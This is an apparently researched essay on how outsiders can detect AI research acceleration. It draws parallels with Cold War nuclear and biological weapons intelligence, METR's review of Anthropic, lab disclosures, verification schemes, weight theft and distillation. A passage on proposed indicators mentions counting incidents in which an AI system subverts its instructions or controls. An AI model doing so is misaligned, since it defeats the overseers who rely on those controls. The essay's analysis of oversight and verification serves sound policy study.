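By the end of 1960, photographs of the construction site at Dimona had made the reactor hard to deny, but they did not settle whether Israel wanted a bomb. Research reactors also make plutonium, which can't be used in a weapon until a reprocessing plant separates it from the fuel. Such plants are harder to recognise than reactors, and Schoeppner describes one design that would fit inside an ordinary industrial building, with the kind of tanks dairies use. Israel put its plant underground, where the American scientists who visited Dimona in the 1960s never saw it. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and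 Cohen, 2024) describes an American intelligence report of December 1960 that correctly stated that Dimona would have a reprocessing plant and was for weapons. Every later report Burr and Cohen know of left the reprocessing question open until the late 1960s, so analysts became less certain of the site's purpose even as their information about it improved.

On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told a press conference in Washington about a secret nuclear site at Natanz, in Iran. The group's source is still disputed, and American intelligence may well have known about the site already. That December David Albright, who had worked on the krypton estimate, and Corey Hinderstein published commercial satellite images of large halls under construction there below ground level. They argued that Iran was building a plant to enrich uranium with centrifuges,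 fast-spinning cylinders that separate lighter uranium from heavier. Centrifuges use little power and emit almost nothing, so without the tip the halls could have passed for a military bunker.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the Iranian site in February 2003. They found a pilot plant with more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuges in place, and preparations for a main plant with more than 50,000. Later that year they found particles of highly enriched uranium in swab samples. Iran said it had never made such material and blamed contaminated parts bought abroad, an explanation the agency eventually found the evidence largely supported. The centrifuges did not show what Iran intended either, because the same machines can enrich uranium to the low level used in power stations or the much higher level used in bombs.

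### The missing papers

In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. In early 1942, Flerov, then a lieutenant, looked through foreign journals and found that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start its own program.

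This was a good inference, though silence can have other causes in wartime. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most of the physicists had gone to do war work. The American silence was suspicious because fission had recently been one of the liveliest subjects in physics. American physicists had agreed to hold back their papers in 1940, two years before the Manhattan Project began, so Flerov could infer from the silence that they had something to hide, but not how far they had got. When he wrote to Stalin, the Americans were still eight months away from their first chain reaction.

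It is also unclear how much the letter mattered. Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that a spy had already sent Moscow a British report in October 1941 showing that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project only in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work.

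### Factories that could make vaccines

Biopreparat, the organisation behind much of the Soviet biological weapons program, is a harder case. The Soviet government set it up in the early 1970s as a civilian enterprise, and it made vaccines and other medical products as well as developing weapons. Its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan operated under cover as a maker of agricultural products and had ten 20,000-litre fermenters (tanks for growing microbes).

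Satellites could photograph the buildings, fences and storage bunkers at biological weapons plants. But a legitimate factory that works with dangerous microbes also needs fermenters, cold stores, special ventilation and guards. Suppose nine in ten weapons plants have some visible feature, and six in ten legitimate plants of this sort have it too. An analyst who thought a site was equally likely to be either before seeing the feature should then put the probability of a weapons plant at only 60%. More such features add little evidence if they tend to occur together.

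Biological weapons programs had no equivalent of krypton-85, since good filters keep microbes inside a building. They also didn't need a large stockpile, because a country can keep small vials and grow the weapon when it wants it. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about 280 trillion descendants after a day, if it has enough food. Stepnogorsk was largely a reserve, meant to start full production if war threatened, and photographs of an idle plant reveal little. The 1972 treaty also allowed countries to keep dangerous microbes for vaccines and other protective work, so whether a site broke the treaty could depend on what the people there intended to do.

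In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which was not part of Biopreparat, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Anthrax occurs in livestock in the region, and some American scientists found the explanation credible. In 1992 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson was able to visit the city and map where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died farther along the same line. This established that the anthrax came from the laboratory, but only thirteen years after the leak, and the map gave no evidence of what Biopreparat was doing elsewhere.

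Western governments needed human sources to understand the Soviet biological weapons program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program from the inside. When British and American experts toured four of its sites in January 1991, their hosts still insisted that the work was defensive.

### A better machine in the same place

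American intelligence eventually became very good at finding nuclear sites. Bukharin reports that by 1965 it had correctly identified every Soviet centre for producing plutonium or enriched uranium. It apparently missed some of the places that made non-nuclear parts for warheads, which looked much like other factories and institutes. It also had great difficulty learning what happened inside the buildings it could see.

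Verkh-Neyvinsk, where Reeves had measured the power supply so well, is the best example. A pilot centrifuge plant had been running there since 1957, and a full industrial one was operating by 1964. In an estimate that year, American intelligence judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely because the Soviet Union had such large gaseous diffusion plants. Centrifuges need only a few per cent of the electricity that diffusion needs for the same amount of enrichment, so the new plant hardly showed in the power supply. When Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuges, went home and patented a design in the West, the Soviets decided not to object, to avoid drawing attention to the plant.

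Reeves's method relied on output being proportional to power, which holds only while the technology stays the same. More generally, a bomb program needed physical plants and could not make plutonium without making krypton, so signatures were good evidence of sites and materials. They were weaker evidence of purpose, since a reactor or a fermenter can serve more than one. They were weakest as evidence of the rate of progress, because much progress comes from getting more out of the same inputs. An AI lab that finds a better algorithm can likewise get more out of the chips already in its data centres.

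## What outsiders can see of AI acceleration

AI research runs on chips, and large numbers of chips need electricity, cooling and land that a lab can't easily hide. Outsiders can therefore estimate how much computing a frontier lab might have, but they have far less evidence of how the lab uses it.

### Finding the data centres

The chips in an AI data centre exchange data constantly, so engineers pack them close together, which concentrates their heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia cabinet that holds 72 AI chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. Fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water, and large chillers or cooling towers release it into the air. The chillers and towers have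 to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them.

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so the cooling has to match the power supply. An analyst can count the chillers, look up how much heat each model removes and work out roughly how much power the site can use. Dated pictures also show when each building gets its chillers, and therefore roughly when its computers start running. Permits can provide a second estimate, because data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts and large sets of them fall under American air-pollution rules. Plans for one data centre in Project Rainier, which Amazon and Anthropic are developing, list 238 generators. If each produced 2.5 megawatts, together they could supply nearly 600 megawatts, though some are probably spares.

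OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas covers 875 acres and had about 3,000 workers on it in July 2025. Its developer planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts, somewhat more than Seattle uses on average. At 100 kilowatts per cabinet, that could power at most 12,000 cabinets, or 864,000 chips, and fewer in practice because cooling also uses power. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 2 × 10²¹ calculations per second. The 25,000 chips that probably trained GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, performed about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ per second, so Abilene would be about 270 times as fast.

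Epoch AI concludes that a project on this scale is much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. That seems right, but size is only part of the reason. The wartime uranium plants were also vast, but Germany had no way to buy satellite images of them.

The method works worst on small sites. A data centre with less power in each cabinet can use ordinary air conditioning, and from above it may look like any other warehouse. Splitting one large training run among many such buildings is difficult because every link between sites can fail, and Epoch AI expected companies to keep training at single sites for about two years. Research agents are easier to spread across sites because each copy needs only a few machines and the copies can work on separate problems. Permits can also lag behind construction. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly built its first Colossus data centre in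 122 days after being told it would take two years, and it may have installed gas turbines before it had permits for them.

A picture of a data center also doesn't show whose work is running inside. Labs rent much of their computing from cloud companies, and Epoch AI admits that outsiders often don't know for sure who is using a finished site.

### One building, two uses

Even a complete map of the data centres and their tenants would not show whether AI was speeding up AI research. A chip does the same kind of calculation when it answers a customer's question as when it runs an agent debugging the next model's training code. Suppose a lab rents a gigawatt of capacity, uses 600 megawatts for customers and 400 for research, and then moves 200 from customers to research. Its research computing grows by half, while its cooling equipment and total electricity use stay the same. A new building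 would not prove acceleration either, since the lab may be using it to serve paying customers.

Large training runs are somewhat easier to recognise. Thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, while the power used to serve customers varies with the time of day. But an outsider would need detailed meter readings to see this, and power use by AI agents doing research would still look much like power use from serving customers.

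*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, in its autumn assessment of Anthropic, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's speed-up. An outsider who had measured that growth perfectly would have had no reason to expect a speed-up. American analysts were in the same position with the centrifuges at Verkh-Neyvinsk.

### Scores, releases, prices and staff

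Faster research might also show up in a lab's products, financial accounts and staff lists. Benchmark scores, the results of standard tests, come closest to measuring progress. But they can jump because a lab has trained a bigger model or tuned it to the tests. They also flatten once models get nearly every question right, even if progress continues. Outsiders can test only the models a lab lets them use.

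Release dates are a poor guide to pace as well. If new models come out every two months instead of every four, each may be a smaller step. A lab may also hold a model back for safety testing, or because it lacks the chips to serve it to millions of people. Sometimes the withheld model differs little from a public one. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's models, notes that two unreleased models shared dates with public ones and differed from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points on the company's capability index. At the recent trend of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress.

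Prices may fall because better algorithms have made a model cheaper to run, but also because of cheaper chips, a price war or a company's willingness to sell at a loss. Revenue growth is just as ambiguous. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total, combined growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does. For example, if one company has revenue of 4 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue goes from 5 to 24 to 149, which is 4.8-fold growth in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second.

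A lab may stop hiring researchers because agents are doing their work or because it is short of money. Rapid hiring alone may also speed up a lab. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's acceleration.

Silence in the journals is less informative about AI than it was about fission, because AI labs started holding back their methods for commercial reasons well before AI did much of their research. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose GPT-4's size or how it trained the model. Outsiders can therefore infer very little when a lab publishes slightly less than before.

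Seeing several of these traces at once is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one cause can produce them all. A lab with a popular product earns more, buys more chips, hires more researchers and releases better models sooner, whether or not its AI agents do any research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from outsiders whom a lab let in. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, was at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and went through internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no money, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had turned down a job offer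 from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. According to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it included measurements from separate stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts of a future model's results. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between improving capabilities and safety, so METR did not verify that division.

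The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. A single test can't track several years of progress, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later models pass nearly all of an easy one. The index therefore combines many tests, estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability. Progress is measured in points gained per year.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent trend is 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. To place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, METR used the date on which most employees could start using a model.

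The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

| What goes into the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier pace |
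|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Anthropic's models before METR added the newest internal ones | about 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| A one-off jump with Mythos, then a steeper trend | 1.63 |
| Judgement of most of the METR team, on all the evidence | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise them) |

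METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The row with a one-off jump comes from dprkay, who suspects that Claude Mythos Preview produced a large single gain and that using it then sped up staff moderately. Such a jump need not happen again, so it affects forecasts differently from a steeper trend, which would keep adding to the total. METR's newest data from unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration.

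These figures cover well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. They may not carry over to messier work, such as deciding which research idea deserves a month of someone's time. The team based its conclusion of "about twice as fast" only partly on the index, and not every member agreed with it.

It is harder to tell how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR guessed that AI's share was about 80% by October 2026, and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. The interviews suggest how this could happen. Brinsa reports that a researcher told METR people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the best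 internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" in this area. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

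Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions, which is a reason not to rely on evaluators' complaints alone to judge how much a company withholds.

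The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Anyone can dispute the 1.9 figure, and a forum user did so within days by redrawing the chart. The 80% figure is harder to dispute because, as Cotra points out, METR's reasons for it are among the redacted parts. Publishing everything might still not settle the matter, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to put it together.

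### Two versions of a risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report and kept a fuller version private, though METR was able to read it. In the public version the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The threshold in its own policy is a doubled pace plausibly caused by AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident that the speed-up was below a factor of 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered further gains.

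The private version was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures in the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

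The published sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best estimate. But it would have been true for any factor from just over 1 to 1.99, so a reader could not tell a modest speed-up from one just below the threshold. A lab can hide the size of its speed-up this way without saying anything false.

Informed outsiders underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. By late September Anthropic was publicly estimating at least 1.5 times. In early November it stated in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

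METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. That warning is less useful if the public learns in November that a lab may have crossed the threshold in July.

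### What labs publish about themselves

OpenAI gave its own account on 6 September, including the figure of 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday. It said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers ran agents throughout the day, often several at once, and they contributed code faster and ran more experiments. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up or deploy a system.

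Those caveats matter because nearly all the September measures count activity. If an agent spends three days on an idea that fails, that still counts as three workdays. In a follow-up on 18 November, OpenAI divided its measures into inputs, process and outputs, and added its own version of the Epoch AI index. The index is the most useful measure for judging the pace of progress because it tracks what the models can do rather than how much work they do. However, OpenAI chose the measures and the data itself, and no outside team has checked them as METR did at Anthropic.

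Outsiders sometimes use models to work out what a published number implies. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, used the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic to estimate how much more each researcher was producing overall. Under standard economic assumptions, every model gave more than a twofold gain from coding agents alone. This result holds only if new code is as good and as concise as old code, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

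Staff surveys are unreliable evidence of AI acceleration, even if they seem more direct, because people are bad at judging how much faster a tool makes them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and objected that the company had surveyed too few people, framed the survey poorly and offered answers that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR accepted that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

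### Better indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 indicators that labs, governments and independent groups could track. Some measure ability, such as tests of AI on research tasks or randomised trials that compare people and AI systems. Others measure what happens in practice: how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a lab employs, how it divides its computing power, how often it uses AI for high-stakes decisions, and what its AI systems have permission to do. The indicators also cover oversight, through counts of incidents in which an AI system subverts its instructions or controls and later reviews of how many errors human checkers missed.

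One indicator is the capital share of research spending, the part spent on computing and other equipment rather than on people. If a lab spends $3 billion on research computing and $1 billion on researchers, the share is 75%. If it then triples its spending on computing and keeps the same payroll, the share rises to 90%. The share would rise if AI agents were taking over the researchers' work, but also if chips became more expensive or people ran bigger experiments. It is therefore more useful when read alongside other indicators. A rising capital share, combined with falling headcount and researchers spending their days reviewing AI output, would be much harder to explain by chip prices or bigger experiments alone.

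The paper suggests that labs start with measures that are easier to collect, such as headcount, computing and surveys, and compare how far AI has automated safety research and capabilities research. Independent groups can estimate headcount and computing use from public sources. For commercially sensitive figures, the paper recommends confidential reports to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. OpenAI's November measures already include how researchers allocate their time and how agent use compares with human labour costs, both of which are close to items on the paper's list. How labs divide their computing, however, is among the figures the paper recommends that governments collect, and Anthropic dropped a related check during METR's visit.

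A government that received such figures would still have to decide whether to believe them. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways for states to verify compliance with rules on AI development without exposing all of a developer's secrets. These methods rely on security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and people, such as through whistleblower programs. For example, a lab might have to declare what its chips ran, while a tamper-resistant device kept records that let inspectors rerun a random sample of the jobs. If the lab misdescribed 1% of its jobs and the inspectors reran 300, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one false entry (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Engineers have yet to build or seriously test much of this equipment.

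Inspectors who rerun a job can learn what the chips calculated but not what the work was for. A research agent and a customer's agent may use the same model on similar code, so inspectors would also need account records to tell them apart. With those records, they could establish how much computing a lab devoted to automated research. To learn how much faster the lab was progressing, they would still need a series of test scores that included its unreleased models.

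## How secret advances reach rivals

A rival that can't measure a lab's progress may still acquire some of its advances. It can steal designs, data or software, rediscover the same methods independently, or imitate a released product by studying it and building something that does the same job. Researchers who change employers also carry knowledge with them. A lab that keeps its best model in-house stops rivals from imitating it, but they can still steal it or rediscover the methods behind it.

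### What Soviet spies delivered

Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Because their accounts agreed, Soviet scientists could be fairly confident that the design was not American disinformation. That mattered to the leaders of the Soviet project, who had reason to fear execution if the first test failed.

The leaked design also helped the Soviets get around a shortage of high-grade uranium ore, which the United States and Britain had tried to buy up worldwide. With the poorer ore they had, the Soviets could make plutonium more quickly and cheaply than they could enrich enough uranium for a simpler bomb, which fires one piece of enriched uranium into another. That simpler design does not work with plutonium. The Western allies' failure to protect information therefore undermined their control of materials.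 Leaks of methods that save computing could similarly undermine limits on selling advanced chips to China.

Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including methods of separating uranium isotopes, plans of the Oak Ridge enrichment plant and data on a Canadian reactor. They also supplied a few physical samples, among them 162 micrograms of uranium-235.

Historians disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence on the American one. On that estimate, spying saved two or three years, and without it the first Soviet test would have come six or seven years after the first American test instead of four. Holloway also stresses that Soviet physicists could use the stolen material because their own research was already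 advanced.

Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), doubts that the Soviets saved any time, because they checked and adapted the spies' data so laboriously. He accepts, however, that the data spared them a lot of uncertainty. Checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, so spying probably saved some time, but Holloway's estimate of two or three years is an expert's judgement rather than a calculation. Greater certainty could matter too, because a government that knows it will soon have a weapon can take risks that it would avoid if it were only hoping for one.

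### The Smyth Report

The Soviets also learned a great deal from the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that the American government published within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima. Readers learned how large the effort had been and which methods of separating isotopes the Americans had pursued, and they could guess from the omissions which methods had probably failed. Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers they were drafting. Material from spies filled some of the report's gaps.

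Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, was obsessive about security but supported publishing the Smyth Report, the official 1945 account of the project. Officials thought the public should know about the bomb and that the Soviets would soon learn most of the report's contents anyway. They also hoped that a clear line between open and secret information would stop former employees from leaking details piecemeal. Groves thought the most technical secrets were the valuable ones. His critics thought the general outline would save a rival more time, and the historian Michael Gordin judges that the critics were "more right than wrong".

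When an AI lab announces a new kind of model, rivals learn that the approach works and is worth funding, even if the lab withholds every detail of its method.

### What a thief could take from an AI lab

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. The files can be terabytes in size, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that copying them would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access. A thief with enough suitable chips could use the stolen model almost immediately, including for AI research, but would not learn from the weights how to train the next model.

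Methods stay useful for longer, but how much a stolen method helps a rival depends on where progress comes from. If progress comes mainly from more computing, a clever algorithm is of limited help to a poorly equipped rival, whereas if it comes from a few key insights, those could fit on a page and help a great deal. Other knowledge is hard to steal because nobody has written it down, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which ideas deserve a month of work.

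A thief could also take plans and internal measurements, such as what the lab will train next, which experiments failed and how fast its models are improving. These matter especially for concealment of degree, because a rival that obtained one accurate internal chart would know about the speed-up even if it did not know how to reproduce it.

Most of the Manhattan Project's spies acted out of sympathy for the Soviet Union. Money is likely to matter more in private companies, where the penalties for stealing secrets are usually lighter. A. Q. Khan is a closer precedent than Fuchs in that respect. Khan was a Pakistani engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the civilian uranium-enrichment industry in the 1970s. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan from a company whose security was weaker than a weapons laboratory's.

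Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have proposed five levels of security for AI models. These range from keeping out amateur hackers to withstanding the most capable state agencies, which may have more than a thousand people and be willing to spend years on one target. AI Frontiers concluded in April 2025 that reaching the highest level would require security never before seen in AI research, including defences that nobody had yet invented. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said that the strictest rules need cover only the small groups working directly with the weights of frontier models, since most staff don't need to read them. But Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet while ensuring that attackers could not extract its weights.

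Labs may have improved their security since then, though they have little reason to publish their weaknesses. A lab that wants to hide a speed-up from a major government should still assume that the government might gain access to its secrets. The public might not find out if it did, because a spy agency that steals a secret usually wants to keep its access.

### Rediscovery with a hint

Academics who rediscovered secret advances in cryptography, up to 16 years after the original discoveries, had no idea that anyone had succeeded before them. AI developers usually have some hint that a rival has succeeded. OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on unusual machine-learning tasks, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the first really capable open-weight reasoning model (one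 whose trained weights anyone can download), R1, four months later. Open-weight developers had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a similar example from biology. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something is possible, others put much more effort into it.

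Holloway estimated that without spies the Soviets would have needed about six years to build a bomb, even though Hiroshima had shown that one would work. This is the nearest nuclear equivalent to AI labs reproducing a method they know exists. The labs have been much quicker, but their record is little guide to how fast they would rediscover a method whose existence nobody had revealed, because outsiders can't time a rediscovery while the method is still secret.

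### How far behind the copies are

A rival can learn more from a finished product than from a hint. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. Soviet engineers took one apart and built a copy, the Tu-4, which first flew in May 1947. Even with an aircraft to study, they took nearly three years from the first landing because they also had to learn how to manufacture its parts.

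The AI equivalent is usually the lag between the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, and the best open-weight models. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model that scored highest on its capability index and counted the days back to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better.

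The estimated lag depends on how "clearly" is defined. The scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times, each time from a new random sample of the benchmark results. They treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these samples, which is a generous test. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

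Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed labs also do not always release their best models.

Results from other tests support the first concern. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put it about eight months behind, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them non-public. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured hacking skills, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but nearly seven on long simulated attacks, though it had fewer of those and treated them as weaker evidence. The gap had been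 six to ten months through most of 2025. Later figures, collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, are also above four months.

| Who measured, and what | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026, many tests combined | Best available on each day | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| AISI, July 2026, hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
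| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026, furniture assembly from photographs | Best tested | about 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the strongest evidence for a shorter lag. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that it outranked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end web coding and tied with Sol in a broader text ranking. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. No single figure for the lag reflects these differences, but six months is probably a better round figure than four.

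These figures measure how long it takes someone to reach a given level and release the result, whether by copying, theft, hiring or their own research, so none of them measures imitation alone.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. This process does not recover the strong model's weights.

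Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, and Epoch AI compares their scores on a mathematics competition. R1 got 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters got 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion got 28.9%, so small models evidently can't learn everything the original can do.

Some AI companies have been accused of distilling competitors' models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, reports that Anthropic also attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. By September the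 figure tied to Alibaba had reached 151 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. That month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory of September 2026, calling distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. They alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on American models' outputs. If the claim about R1 is right, imitation partly explains why it followed o1 so quickly.

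The newsletter Interconnects disagrees about Kimi K3, arguing that distillation contributed relatively little to it, if anything. It credits Moonshot with good work on data, algorithms and scale. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) similarly attributes the success of another Chinese developer, Z.ai, mainly to its long experience. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. His argument concerns motive and does not rebut the counts.

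The counts show how hard a company tried to collect answers, but not how much its model improved as a result. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the American data, and nobody has published such a comparison. SCSP, which is alarmed by the practice, concedes that benchmark scores can't separate gains due to distillation from Chinese companies' own progress.

The most useful estimate, though based on patchy evidence, is Epoch AI's that distillation might let a lab reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing. But Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation can close a gap that large. A lab that uses distillation probably still needs to train its model by trial and error for it to reason well on many kinds of tasks.

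Distillation also depends on access to the model. SCSP reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. MiniMax could not have done so with a model that only Anthropic's staff were using.

### Does AI spread faster?

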